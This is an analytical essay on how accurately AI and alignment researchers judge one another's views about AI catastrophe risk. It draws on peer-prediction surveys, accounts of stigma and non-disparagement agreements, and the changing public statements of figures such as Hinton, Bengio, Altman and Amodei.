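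Of the respondents who expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world in future, 32% still thought an AI catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not expect a good effect. Michael and colleagues infer that many respondents either thought a catastrophe plausible but unlikely, or thought the possible benefits large enough to outweigh it.

The meta-question has the same limits. A respondent could correctly predict that about a third of the field would tick "agree" but wrongly assume that those colleagues had in mind a remote possibility rather than a serious danger. Detecting that mistake would require asking researchers for numerical estimates and then asking them to predict their colleagues' estimates.

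### Who answered, and why they ticked what they ticked

The survey reached people mainly through Twitter, mailing lists and the investigators' own contacts. More than three-quarters of respondents followed NLP discussions on Twitter. US residents made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, while residents of Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Of the respondents, 73% were academics and 41% were professors or senior managers. Michael and colleagues chose not to adjust the results for these imbalances. They had too few Asian respondents to represent everyone who didn't reply, and those few were probably unusual.

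Respondents were predicting the views of all 6,323 people, but the survey measured the views of only the 327 who answered. If 25% of the people who didn't answer thought a catastrophe plausible, the figure for the whole group would be about 26%, and the prediction of 37% would be 11 points too high. If 50% of them did, the prediction would be 12 points too low. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on their figure of 36% would be about five points either way.

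Respondents may also have had the wrong group in mind when predicting their peers' views. Michael and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the large errors on other subjects. For example, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. Respondents who assumed that many others taking the survey worked in industry would have underestimated how many agreed.

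Some predictions were probably careless. In a separate question, respondents ranked five possible sources of the next decade's most influential advances by how popular they thought each would be. One in five put "other" first, even though very few people had chosen it. Michael and colleagues concluded that these respondents had probably entered their rankings in reverse order, and flipped them. They had no similar way to identify people who misread the percentage questions.

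Michael and colleagues also warn that the answers fall somewhere between belief and signalling. A respondent may agree with a statement because it seems to need saying, given what everyone else takes for granted, or may reject it because it sounds like the slogan of a camp they dislike. For example, someone who thought AI could well cause a catastrophe, but who found the people who talk about it irritating, might have ticked "weakly disagree" even on an anonymous form.

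They argue that this should affect the predictions and the answers equally, so comparing them is still meaningful. That seems right if the aim is to test how well researchers predicted their colleagues' answers, which is what the survey asked them to do. But the comparison is weaker evidence that researchers knew what their colleagues privately thought. If the answers were partly signalling, respondents who had learned from years of conversation how their colleagues signal would have predicted the answers well without knowing the private views behind them.

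### Safety researchers on one another

AI safety researchers might be expected to know each other's views on risk better than NLP researchers do, since risk is the subject of their work. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, tested this on about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. Berg and his co-authors work at AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research. They recruited almost all respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk at length, and promised a $40 donation for each eligible participant.

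The survey presented each statement twice, once beginning "I think" and once as a claim about what the alignment research community as a whole believes. Respondents rated both versions on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

Most respondents did not expect AGI within the next five years, but they thought the community did. The answers about superintelligent AI showed a similar mismatch. These mismatches fit the definition of pluralistic ignorance better than anything the NLP survey found on AGI or catastrophe. However, the mistake was about when AGI would arrive, and a researcher's view on that doesn't determine whether they expect it to end in catastrophe.

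Respondents also expected the community to see safety work as conflicting with capabilities work, which is research that makes AI systems more powerful. But most respondents disagreed that the two goals were mutually exclusive, and most rejected the idea that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities. Berg and colleagues guess that respondents thought capabilities were already advancing so fast that alignment research would add little to that progress, but the survey didn't ask for reasons.

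Both errors run in the same direction. Alignment researchers thought their colleagues expected AGI sooner than they did, and were more wary of work that might speed it up than they were. If the most alarmed people in a community write the most, its members will tend to make mistakes like these. Korte's Vassar students made a similar one when they took the most liberal people on campus for the norm. But this is only one possible explanation, because the survey has no data on who writes what.

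The same people predicted one another's research priorities well. They correctly expected their peers to be most enthusiastic about testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and working out what happens inside them, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. Priorities may be easier to predict than AGI timelines because they show in colleagues' daily work. But like the NLP researchers, they underestimated agreement on another question. More than 55% agreed that alignment research should draw on more disciplines, though they had expected a lukewarm response.

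The wording leaves some doubt about the five-year result. Someone who agrees that "the community as a whole" expects AGI within five years has not said what share of its members do, and may be thinking of its leading organisations or best-known writers. The five-point scale also reduces probabilities to something like yes or no. If every researcher put the chance of AGI within five years at 40%, each could truthfully disagree that they expected it. But each would also hear colleagues discuss it as a real possibility, and might conclude that they expected it. That misjudgement would come mostly from the survey's phrasing.

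The respondents were also LessWrong readers who volunteered, so they may differ from other alignment researchers. Only about 40% had worked in the field for two years or more, and newcomers may know the community mainly from what it publishes.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the findings, adds about 250 people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and funds much AI safety work. This group excluded technical alignment researchers. Its members predicted that their community would rate AI risk and other existential risks as the most promising causes, with an average of 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. Most rated work on AI risk "somewhat promising" and thought that others would rate it "very promising". AE Studio notes that the movement's largest funders put more money into these causes than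 members' own ratings would suggest, and that members may have inferred the community's opinion from the funding.

These people were mostly not AI researchers, and how promising a cause is depends on more than how dangerous the problem is. Still, they overestimated their peers' concern. In a community where worry about AI brings money and standing, people may think everyone else is more convinced than they are themselves.

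### Guessing the answers to Bensinger's survey

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation known for its pessimism, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied. Before publishing the answers, he posted the questions on a forum as *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* and invited readers to guess the results.

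One reader, whose own answer to the question about safety research was about 4%, predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6%. The true figures were 30% and 20%. Another expected averages of around 20% for both questions. A more detailed set of guesses gave a mean for each organisation:

| Organisation | Too little safety research: guess | Actual | AI not doing what was intended: guess | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
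| OpenAI | 11% | 13% | 15% | 21% |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 7% | 19% | 11% | 27% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 15% | 39% | 18% | 39% |
| MIRI | 50% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Open Philanthropy, a funder | 6% | 16% | 8% | 35% |

All ten guesses were too low, although the reader ranked the organisations roughly correctly and predicted that MIRI would be far above the rest. The reader attributed the low guesses to their own relative optimism about AI, an example of the false consensus effect.

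Bensinger, who was more worried, instead overestimated his peers' concern. He had claimed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of disaster from too little safety research above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who fitted his description, 11 did, or 58%. He thought the field might have changed since he first made the prediction in 2017, or that the claim might have been wrong from the start.

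Some people's errors did not lean toward their own opinions. In the discussion after the results came out, one person who had forecast a median of 10% for the safety research question said their own answer had been 20%, which was the actual median. They had thought they were among the more worried people.

These results are weak evidence that safety researchers were more worried than their own community realised. The people guessing were a few volunteers on a forum, not a sample of the group they were guessing about, so this was not a meta-question in the usual sense. The survey's respondents were also a small and possibly unusual group. More than 60% of the people Bensinger contacted didn't reply, and those who did knew that the survey came from someone at MIRI. The averages for single organisations are based on a handful of people each, with only five from MIRI.

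The choice of sample makes a large difference. A 2020 survey sent to several of the same organisations, and to a number of others, asked for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. It counted more kinds of disaster than Bensinger's questions did, so its numbers should have been higher, but its 75 respondents gave lower ones, with a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. The reader who predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% was much closer to these figures than to Bensinger's.

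One person who took the 2020 survey recalled worrying that their answers would make them or their community look weird, because they were giving 65% to things that they expected many respected colleagues to put at 10%. They gave their real numbers anyway. If those things were close to the survey's main question, they had guessed their colleagues' views well, since the median answer was 10%, and their own view was in fact unusual. Someone who feels alone in their view may be right about that or may have misjudged everyone else, and only a comparison with what others think can settle which.

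### The 2016 survey, and the lack of recent ones

Before any of these surveys, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers about the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, which it defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One question asked how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when this would happen, with the options "a lot", "a moderate amount" and "not much". AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains the full question.

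More than half chose "not much", although the forecasts varied widely. On one summary measure, researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. AI Impacts concludes that researchers didn't seem to realise how much their predictions varied. That resembles Allport's illusion of universality.

The conclusion is reasonable but not certain. "Not much" could mean five years to one person and thirty to another. If most forecasts are close to a typical value and a minority are far from it, more than half of the respondents can be right that they are close to the typical researcher, even though forecasts across the field vary widely. A researcher in Beijing and another in Toronto could also each be right that they agree with the people they know. The item was also about timing, and respondents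 didn't have to predict anyone's answer.

The same survey asked how far misunderstandings of AI research explained people's concerns about future risks from AI. Grace (2017), who helped to run it, reports that most of the 118 who answered thought misunderstandings were largely to blame. This isn't a question about peers either, since "people" could include journalists and film-goers. But Grace suspects that some respondents had misread the people who worry. Her impression, which she calls weak, is that AI researchers often see no reason to worry about things decades away, so they assume that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon, and dismiss the worry as ignorance of how hard the problem is. The worried person may in fact have the same dates in mind as they do.

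If she is right, a researcher could know exactly how many colleagues were worried and still be mistaken about why. None of the surveys would detect this, because they ask people to predict which answer their colleagues will choose, not why they will choose it.

A limited search turned up no survey from 2025 or 2026 that asked AI researchers to predict their colleagues' views on risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) instead tries to explain the disagreement by examining the beliefs behind it and AI experts' familiarity with safety research, and finds that many have had little exposure to the field's central ideas. CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, polled the alignment community with 14 statements for a panel of researchers and 15 for forum readers, but asked both groups only for their own views.

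The figures on catastrophe therefore describe one branch of AI in the spring of 2022. When Michael and colleagues published them a year later, they noted that opinions might already have changed, because GPT-4 had since come out and some researchers were calling it a step towards AGI. Researchers' guesses about one another's views may also have changed, and not necessarily by the same amount.

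## The argument that stigma makes researchers understate concern

If researchers risk harm by admitting that they worry about AI, they will look calmer than they are. Admitting it may make them sound like fans of science fiction, lose them a job, grant or publication, or get them into trouble with an employer. Safety advocates have no reason to hide that they are worried, but they may understate how worried they are so that politicians will listen. Nearly all the evidence for these pressures is testimony, which can't show how many people understate their concern because of them.

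### A subject that sounded like science fiction

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside described the culture of machine learning for effective altruists who hoped to influence it. They wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" were "generally toxic words" in the field, and that researchers often derided talk of superintelligence as "not serious", "not grounded" or "science fiction".

Hendrycks and Woodside blamed this partly on the "AI winter", when interest in the field collapsed after researchers had promised too much. They compared AGI to nuclear fusion, another subject with a long history of overpromising. Mentioning AGI had become somewhat easier in industry, but less so in universities.

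A taboo that comes from past hype discourages talk about AGI in general, whether hopeful or worried. Someone who expects AGI to cure every disease has as much reason to keep quiet as someone who expects it to kill everyone, so the public debate would underrepresent both. But the worried researcher has the harder case to make, because warnings about AGI seem pointless to people who think AGI is a fantasy.

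Another reason they gave was that safety researchers had done little good work compared with how much they complained, and had made themselves unpopular. A researcher who finds safety people tiresome isn't necessarily hiding concern about AI risk, and may sincerely think they are wrong.

This part of their account rested mainly on Hendrycks's personal experience. A reader commenting on the post objected that the 2016 AI Impacts survey seemed to show researchers taking the subject more seriously than the post described. One of the authors replied that surveys don't always capture how people feel about a research area or the people working in it. The author also said that someone can agree that an argument points to an important problem without thinking people should be working on it now, and that Hendrycks's experience was more recent than the survey.

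The reply is reasonable, since ticking a box on an anonymous form is much easier than defending an unpopular idea in front of colleagues. But the claim then depends on the impressions of one researcher, who worked in the area he thought others looked down on. In the survey of language-processing researchers that same year, most respondents said anonymously that understanding AGI and its risks should be a priority for their field, and they estimated fairly accurately how many others would agree. They may still have avoided the subject at conferences, where a few scoffing colleagues can make it awkward.

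### Reviewers, grants and careers

Hendrycks and Woodside's description of academic life makes it understandable that researchers would fear losing a job or a grant over AI risk, though they don't name anyone who did. They report that doctoral students at top universities publish a median of two lead-author papers at leading conferences in five or six years. Those students' research topics depend heavily on their advisers' grants, most of which come from government agencies.

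Peer review is also erratic. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. If both had chosen at random, the figure would have been 77.5%.

A student who has few papers and faces unpredictable reviewers has good reason to leave out anything that might annoy one of them. The student also can't learn much from the reviewers' decision. If a paper that mentions human extinction is rejected, the subject may have been to blame, or another committee might have accepted the same paper. Students could therefore believe for years that there is a penalty for raising the subject without finding out how large it is, or whether it exists.

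Anonymous reviews would be a good place to look for a penalty for voicing concern. In the wine-tasting experiment by Willer and his colleagues, students who had gone along with the group marked down a dissenter only when the others could see their grades. An anonymous reviewer has less of an audience to impress, so contempt for AI risk in a review is more likely to be sincere. If it is, fewer researchers are secretly worried than the stigma argument suggests, but those who are worried have more to fear from speaking up.

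In one clear case, researchers adjusted what they wrote to suit academic readers. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) argued in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that safety should be a leading research priority, as it is with other powerful technologies, and described four problems ready for research. The next year, in the same series of posts as the remark about toxic words, Hendrycks explained that much of the paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". He then discussed many of the same problems as ways to reduce that risk.

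This is better evidence than a general impression of the field, because one person wrote for two audiences and explained the difference. But he left something out of the paper, which is different from stating something false in it. The omission was also limited, since the paper had "Safety" in its title and named one of its four problems "Alignment", and two of its four authors worked at Google and OpenAI. Readers could tell that the authors cared about safety, though perhaps not how much they thought was at stake.

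### Why Hinton and Bengio spoke late

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both began warning publicly about AI catastrophe in 2023. They mostly describe having changed their minds, rather than having hidden their fears until then.

Hinton left Google that spring, after ten years there. Fortune (2024) describes the move as an escape from corporate constraints that might have limited what he could say. In a post quoted in WRTV's *godfather of ai quits google sounds alarm on scary tech future* (2023), Hinton wrote that he had left so he could discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which he said had acted very responsibly. He gave a similar reason in 2025 on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO.

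But Hinton hadn't held this worry for long. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (Brown, 2023) reports that he left Google partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Popular Science quotes him as saying he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so. The New York Times reported that he had signed neither of two recent open letters about AI, and had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly before he quit. So his job probably did keep him quiet for a time, but only about a view he had recently formed.

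In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio writes that he read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio understood the argument but didn't take in what it meant for his own career. He believed that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and that society would benefit greatly from AI long before then. He carried on with his research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. He worked at a university, and his account includes little about what other people would have thought of him.

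When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and he came to think, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. TIME reports that he needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust, intellectually and emotionally. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

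Bengio says that people want to see their work as good and that it is painful to think it might be terribly destructive, so they brush the thought aside or find reassuring arguments. Hendrycks and Woodside had also argued that researchers who make AI more capable have an incentive to believe there is no danger, because otherwise they would have to feel guilty or change subjects. Both explanations could hold even if researchers say what they believe. Bengio would probably have given the same answer about how worried he was in an anonymous survey in 2019 as he gave in public.

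Bengio says he was short-sighted and wrong, which makes his account more believable than those of the latecomers who claim to have believed all along. He also corrects a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told the BBC or anyone else. Anyone who judges researchers' views from press coverage would have started with the wrong statement.

### What employers allow

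Employers can limit speech by contract. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just left, said he had refused to sign even though the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back such shares from anyone and that the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI soon told former employees it was releasing them from the promise.

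The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. Whistleblower laws were little help, they said, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, but the one who still worked at Google DeepMind did not.

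Together these documents are the strongest evidence that anything discourages researchers from speaking, because they don't rely on anyone's impression of the mood in the field. They don't show how many of the people who signed had something alarming to say. Someone who has promised not to criticise a company can still give a high P(doom), but may be unable to explain which of the company's decisions led them to it.

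Such a promise can still distort what the public hears, because it discourages only the worried people from speaking. If 40% of the people who leave a company are worried about its work, and the promise makes them a tenth as likely to speak as the others, then by the selective-speech formula about 6% of those who speak are worried. Once the promise becomes public, though, people can stop treating silence as a sign that former employees are content.

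Company leaders may also speak differently in private. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy*, claim that many of them will say privately that progress towards AGI should stop in a saner world, but won't say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race against one another. In July 2026, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* column reported that it had privately asked almost every leading AI builder which risk worried them most, and that almost all named a deadly engineered pathogen. The column claims to state bluntly what they say in private and, "in more careful ways, publicly".

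Neither report names the people it describes, so nobody can compare their private words with their public ones. The Axios column also shows that the worry was already public, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons the previous month. The column is about pathogens that people might make with AI's help, and doesn't address whether builders privately expect AI to escape human control. Even someone who wasn't very worried could answer the question by naming the risk that worries them most. What an executive tells a journalist in private may also be as calculated as a speech, because the journalist is still an audience.

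### Advocates who want to be taken seriously

Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, and Alfour aimed most of their criticism at other people who worry about AI. They had met many people who thought all progress towards AGI should ideally stop, but who argued for something milder because they considered a halt politically impossible. These people feared that voicing a belief that sounded extreme would make others take them less seriously on achievable goals. They took care never to say anything false, but Leahy and Alfour still call this approach lying because it predictably leads others to believe false things.

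They say this caution made their own work harder. When they called for a stop, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. Their main example was support for responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies set out safety measures to adopt as their systems become more dangerous. They thought many supporters of these policies privately wanted a stop but spoke up much more for the policies. If so, each person who emphasised the milder proposal made a stop look less popular than it was, and gave others a reason to do the same.

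Several people who replied objected to the word "lying". One commenter beneath Leahy and Alfour's essay pointed out that someone can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That is dishonest only if the person conceals the preference for $20. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a former Conjecture employee agrees that people who don't state their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else, but says the accusations of lying and cowardice "feel off". She used to make a similar complaint, and became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington.

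A more damaging reply was that many of the accused didn't hold the view they were supposedly hiding. One commenter put P(doom) at roughly 35%, but thought well-designed scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5%, partly by stopping development where necessary. The commenter also thought a pause in training larger models might do little good, while a halt to making advanced chips would do more but be extremely hard to achieve. People with such views can sincerely support scaling policies, and "we should stop" would be a poor summary of what they think.

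Leahy and Alfour had singled out Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, for "the loudest silence". Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views, and that he often said the risk would be lower if people could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. Around the same time, the campaign group ControlAI was driving a truck around Parliament Square in London, playing a video in which he gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. He had therefore stated the danger in public, whatever he thought about a stop. Another defender of scaling policies wrote beneath the essay that he would press a magic button to halt all AGI progress for 50 years, but didn't think asking governments for a general pause was good policy.

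Eli Tyre, who had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating a grant, agreed with most of the essay. He thought many of these people say things they believe but leave out beliefs that would sound too strange. For example, they might argue for regulation by warning that AI could help someone build a bioweapon, which they do think is a real danger, without mentioning that AI could take over. He suspected that some would also understate the risk of a takeover if asked directly, but said he had no specific evidence of this.

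Another commenter offered an example from a 2023 Senate hearing, where a senator asked three witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI. Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute, answered that he didn't know. Tyre thought this was at best misleading if Matheny believed what Tyre expected him to. A third person watched the recording and thought the senator was asking how soon such problems might arise, which Matheny could sincerely not know. A fourth watched it and thought the question also covered whether the risk was real, and that Matheny had avoided that part. The third person then mostly agreed that Matheny seemed to have deliberately avoided discussing the risk. But avoiding a question is not the same as giving a false answer, and the recording can't show what he privately believed.

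Nate Soares of MIRI makes a similar complaint in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), without calling it lying. He describes encouraging the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to say what they really thought. The boldest claim anyone made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought it could start in as little as three years.

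The guests had apparently underestimated how worried the official was, so they hid their own worry. The misjudgment and the concealment would then have reinforced each other. But Soares also reports that some people discount such stories because politicians tend to say what they think their supporters want to hear. If the official was doing that, he was exaggerating his worry to please the guests while they played down their own to please him.

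Soares and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had also been collecting endorsements for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one said they had no time to read it. Most of the people in AI they asked declined to comment, as did most of the elected officials. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would do so publicly.

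That difference between private and public praise might mean that the members agreed with the book but feared how voters or colleagues would react. They may also have been polite, since they gave their private praise directly to its authors rather than anonymously. Or they may have thought the subject important without accepting the claim in the title. The AI researchers who declined to comment could have been afraid, forbidden by their employers, or unconvinced.

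In the discussion of his essay, Soares suggests that advocates understate their concern because they misjudge their audience, confusing their own discomfort about saying something unusual with knowledge that others will react badly to it. One commenter replied that people can hedge for other reasons. With a P(doom) of about 25%, this commenter couldn't honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without knowing what would replace the present situation, and compared the slogan to that of leftists in Iran who had confidently demanded the end of the Shah's regime. Another commenter doubted that the people who drafted SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, had lacked the courage to speak, and thought a stronger bill would have been less likely to pass.

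Soares thought the bill should have said openly that AI threatened human extinction, while a friend who had helped write it thought a milder version might have survived. Soares admits that the bill's failure fits both opinions.

### Climate scientists and the side of least drama

Climate scientists also seem to have understated a danger, and their predictions could be checked. *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer, 2013) found that official assessments had underpredicted some key features of global warming and had overpredicted less often, even though sceptics had often accused climate scientists of alarmism. Its cases include the loss of ozone over the Arctic and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

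Brysse and her colleagues suggest that the bias comes partly from scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. Scientists who follow these norms avoid dramatic claims until the evidence is very strong, so they understate risks more often than they overstate them. They can do this without fearing punishment, and may be just as cautious in private.

Bengio gives a similar example from the early history of nuclear weapons. Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction would work, and considered it conservative to play the possibility down, while Leo Szilard considered it conservative to assume it would work and take precautions. Bengio argues that scientists are right to avoid claims they can't support, but that people deciding what to do should take precautions well before they are certain. A researcher who tells a journalist that there is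 no good evidence for an AI catastrophe may just be avoiding a claim they can't support, and a listener who concludes that the risk is small has misunderstood.

The comparison with climate scientists makes it plausible that AI researchers understate the danger, but it can't show that they do. Measurements later showed that climate scientists' predictions were too low, but a forecast of human extinction can't be checked that way. AI research also has a history of overpromising, so its researchers may be less restrained than climate scientists, or more restrained if they are trying to repair the field's reputation.

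### Whether the stigma has lasted

Those who wrote most about stigma did so between 2022 and 2025, when the reputation of AI risk as a subject was changing fast. By the autumn of 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies had all signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Leahy and Alfour themselves wrote that one could now discuss the risk and "not be a weirdo". After the statement, a researcher who mentioned extinction was repeating something the heads of the industry had said, which makes the concern much harder to dismiss as science fiction.

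But some of the pressures don't depend on how respectable the subject is. A chief executive can say that AI might kill everyone and keep the job, while an engineer who adds that the company should therefore stop building AI is criticising their employer. Academics may still have to persuade reviewers who dislike the subject. Some views about AI risk are also less respectable than others. Someone may now find it easy to call extinction a serious risk but still hesitate to say that it is the most likely outcome, or that governments should shut down the companies.

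Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues that most policy organisations are still too concerned with respectability and with the Overton window, the range of positions considered acceptable in public debate. In his experience, most politicians and members of the public have never heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction, so he thinks the organisations overestimate how much hostility they have to overcome. Alfour helped set up ControlAI's campaign to present that argument to them directly, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

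If he is right, advocates are still cautious even though the stigma that justified their caution has gone, and they will stay cautious as long as they avoid testing how people react. The friend of Soares who had helped write SB 1047 did see some evidence of how people react while advising him on which endorsements of his book would impress people in Washington. As the endorsements came in, the friend said they were "slightly breaking" the friend's idea of what was acceptable to say, but was still unsure whether a blunter bill would have worked two years earlier.

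## The argument that incentives make some researchers overstate concern

People who doubt the warnings about AI often think researchers and companies are under pressure to sound more worried than they are, not less. They give different reasons for this pressure, which lead to different predictions.

AI companies and their employees may overstate concern for commercial reasons. Calling a product powerful enough to end the world may impress investors, or lead to rules that large companies can afford and small rivals can't. If so, we would expect companies to talk more about extinction once they have something to sell, and employees to talk less about it once they leave and no longer stand to gain. There may also be a social incentive, if a high P(doom) or a short timeline (an early predicted date for AGI) brings respect and grants among people who work on AI safety. We would then expect researchers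 to give a higher P(doom) or shorter timelines after they join that community, and when colleagues can see their answers. It is also possible that nobody exaggerates, but a few pessimists speak often while a majority who aren't worried say nothing. In that case, anyone who judges the field by what they hear would overestimate how worried researchers are.

### Who gains from talk of extinction

In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can use and modify, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023). He thought this fear could lead to licensing rules that would crush innovation. Business Insider (2023) summarised his claim as accusing Big Tech of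 lying about some of the risks.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge on social media at about the same time. He accused Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would let a few companies control AI. LeCun and Ng had interests of their own. Licensing could have hurt either Meta, which was giving its models away, or DeepLearning.AI, which Ng had co-founded.

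Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and that this didn't fit the idea of a Big Tech conspiracy. That is a good defence of Hinton, but Ng had accused companies, and a company can exploit a fear that its former employees sincerely hold. Elon Musk, who had recently started an AI company, answered that the danger came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars and not from "some startup in a garage". If he was right, rules could target the largest systems and leave small firms alone.

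Most heads of the largest technology companies have played down the danger of extinction, which they probably wouldn't do if talk of it helped sell technology. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, though Sundar Pichai of Google said that year that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought along researchers including LeCun. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do the world harm.

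Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models. The company's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he calls the claim that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and says overreaction could slow AI adoption.

A defender of the commercial argument can reply that each of these people says whatever suits their company. Limits on training would reduce Nvidia's sales, while a company that sells the most advanced models might welcome a licensing system that kept competitors out. But Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill. Their opposition is only weak evidence that they weren't seeking strict rules, because the bill covered only the most expensive models and would have burdened them more than their smaller rivals.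 An explanation that allows each company a different incentive can fit almost any pattern of statements, so a better test is whether the same person's statements change when their incentives do.

### Altman and Amodei, before and after

Altman sounded most alarmed about AI before he had any to sell. In February 2015, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, reports an interview from that June in which Altman said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He also said that if he were president he might commit $100 billion to safety research.

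In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman signed the statement on extinction risk. That November, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that the world was heading for its best era ever. An essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction, and the only specific harm it named was job disruption. In September 2026, he told the UN Security Council that AI called for "extreme care". The Journal's *'We will slow down as much as necessary'* reports that he also promised a "middle path" between blind optimism and "doomerism".

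This is roughly the opposite of what the advertising argument predicts. But one commenter on the history of Altman's statements suggested that he had used fear of extinction to win funding and support for OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit concerned with safety, and had stopped once profits mattered more. That would explain the record, but so would a sincere change of mind, if working with real systems made him more optimistic.

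Amodei's statements changed in the other direction. In July 2017 he was a researcher at OpenAI, then still a nonprofit. He said in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017) that he saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the likely or default outcome, but said it was worth taking seriously at least as a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme event. He thought there might be a better than even chance that how to make AGI safe would become clear as it came closer. He compared his safety work to installing a fire alarm, which isn't a mistake even if there is never a fire.

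By September 2025, Dario Amodei was running Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his P(doom), he said he hated the term but gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". A year later, he told the UN Security Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

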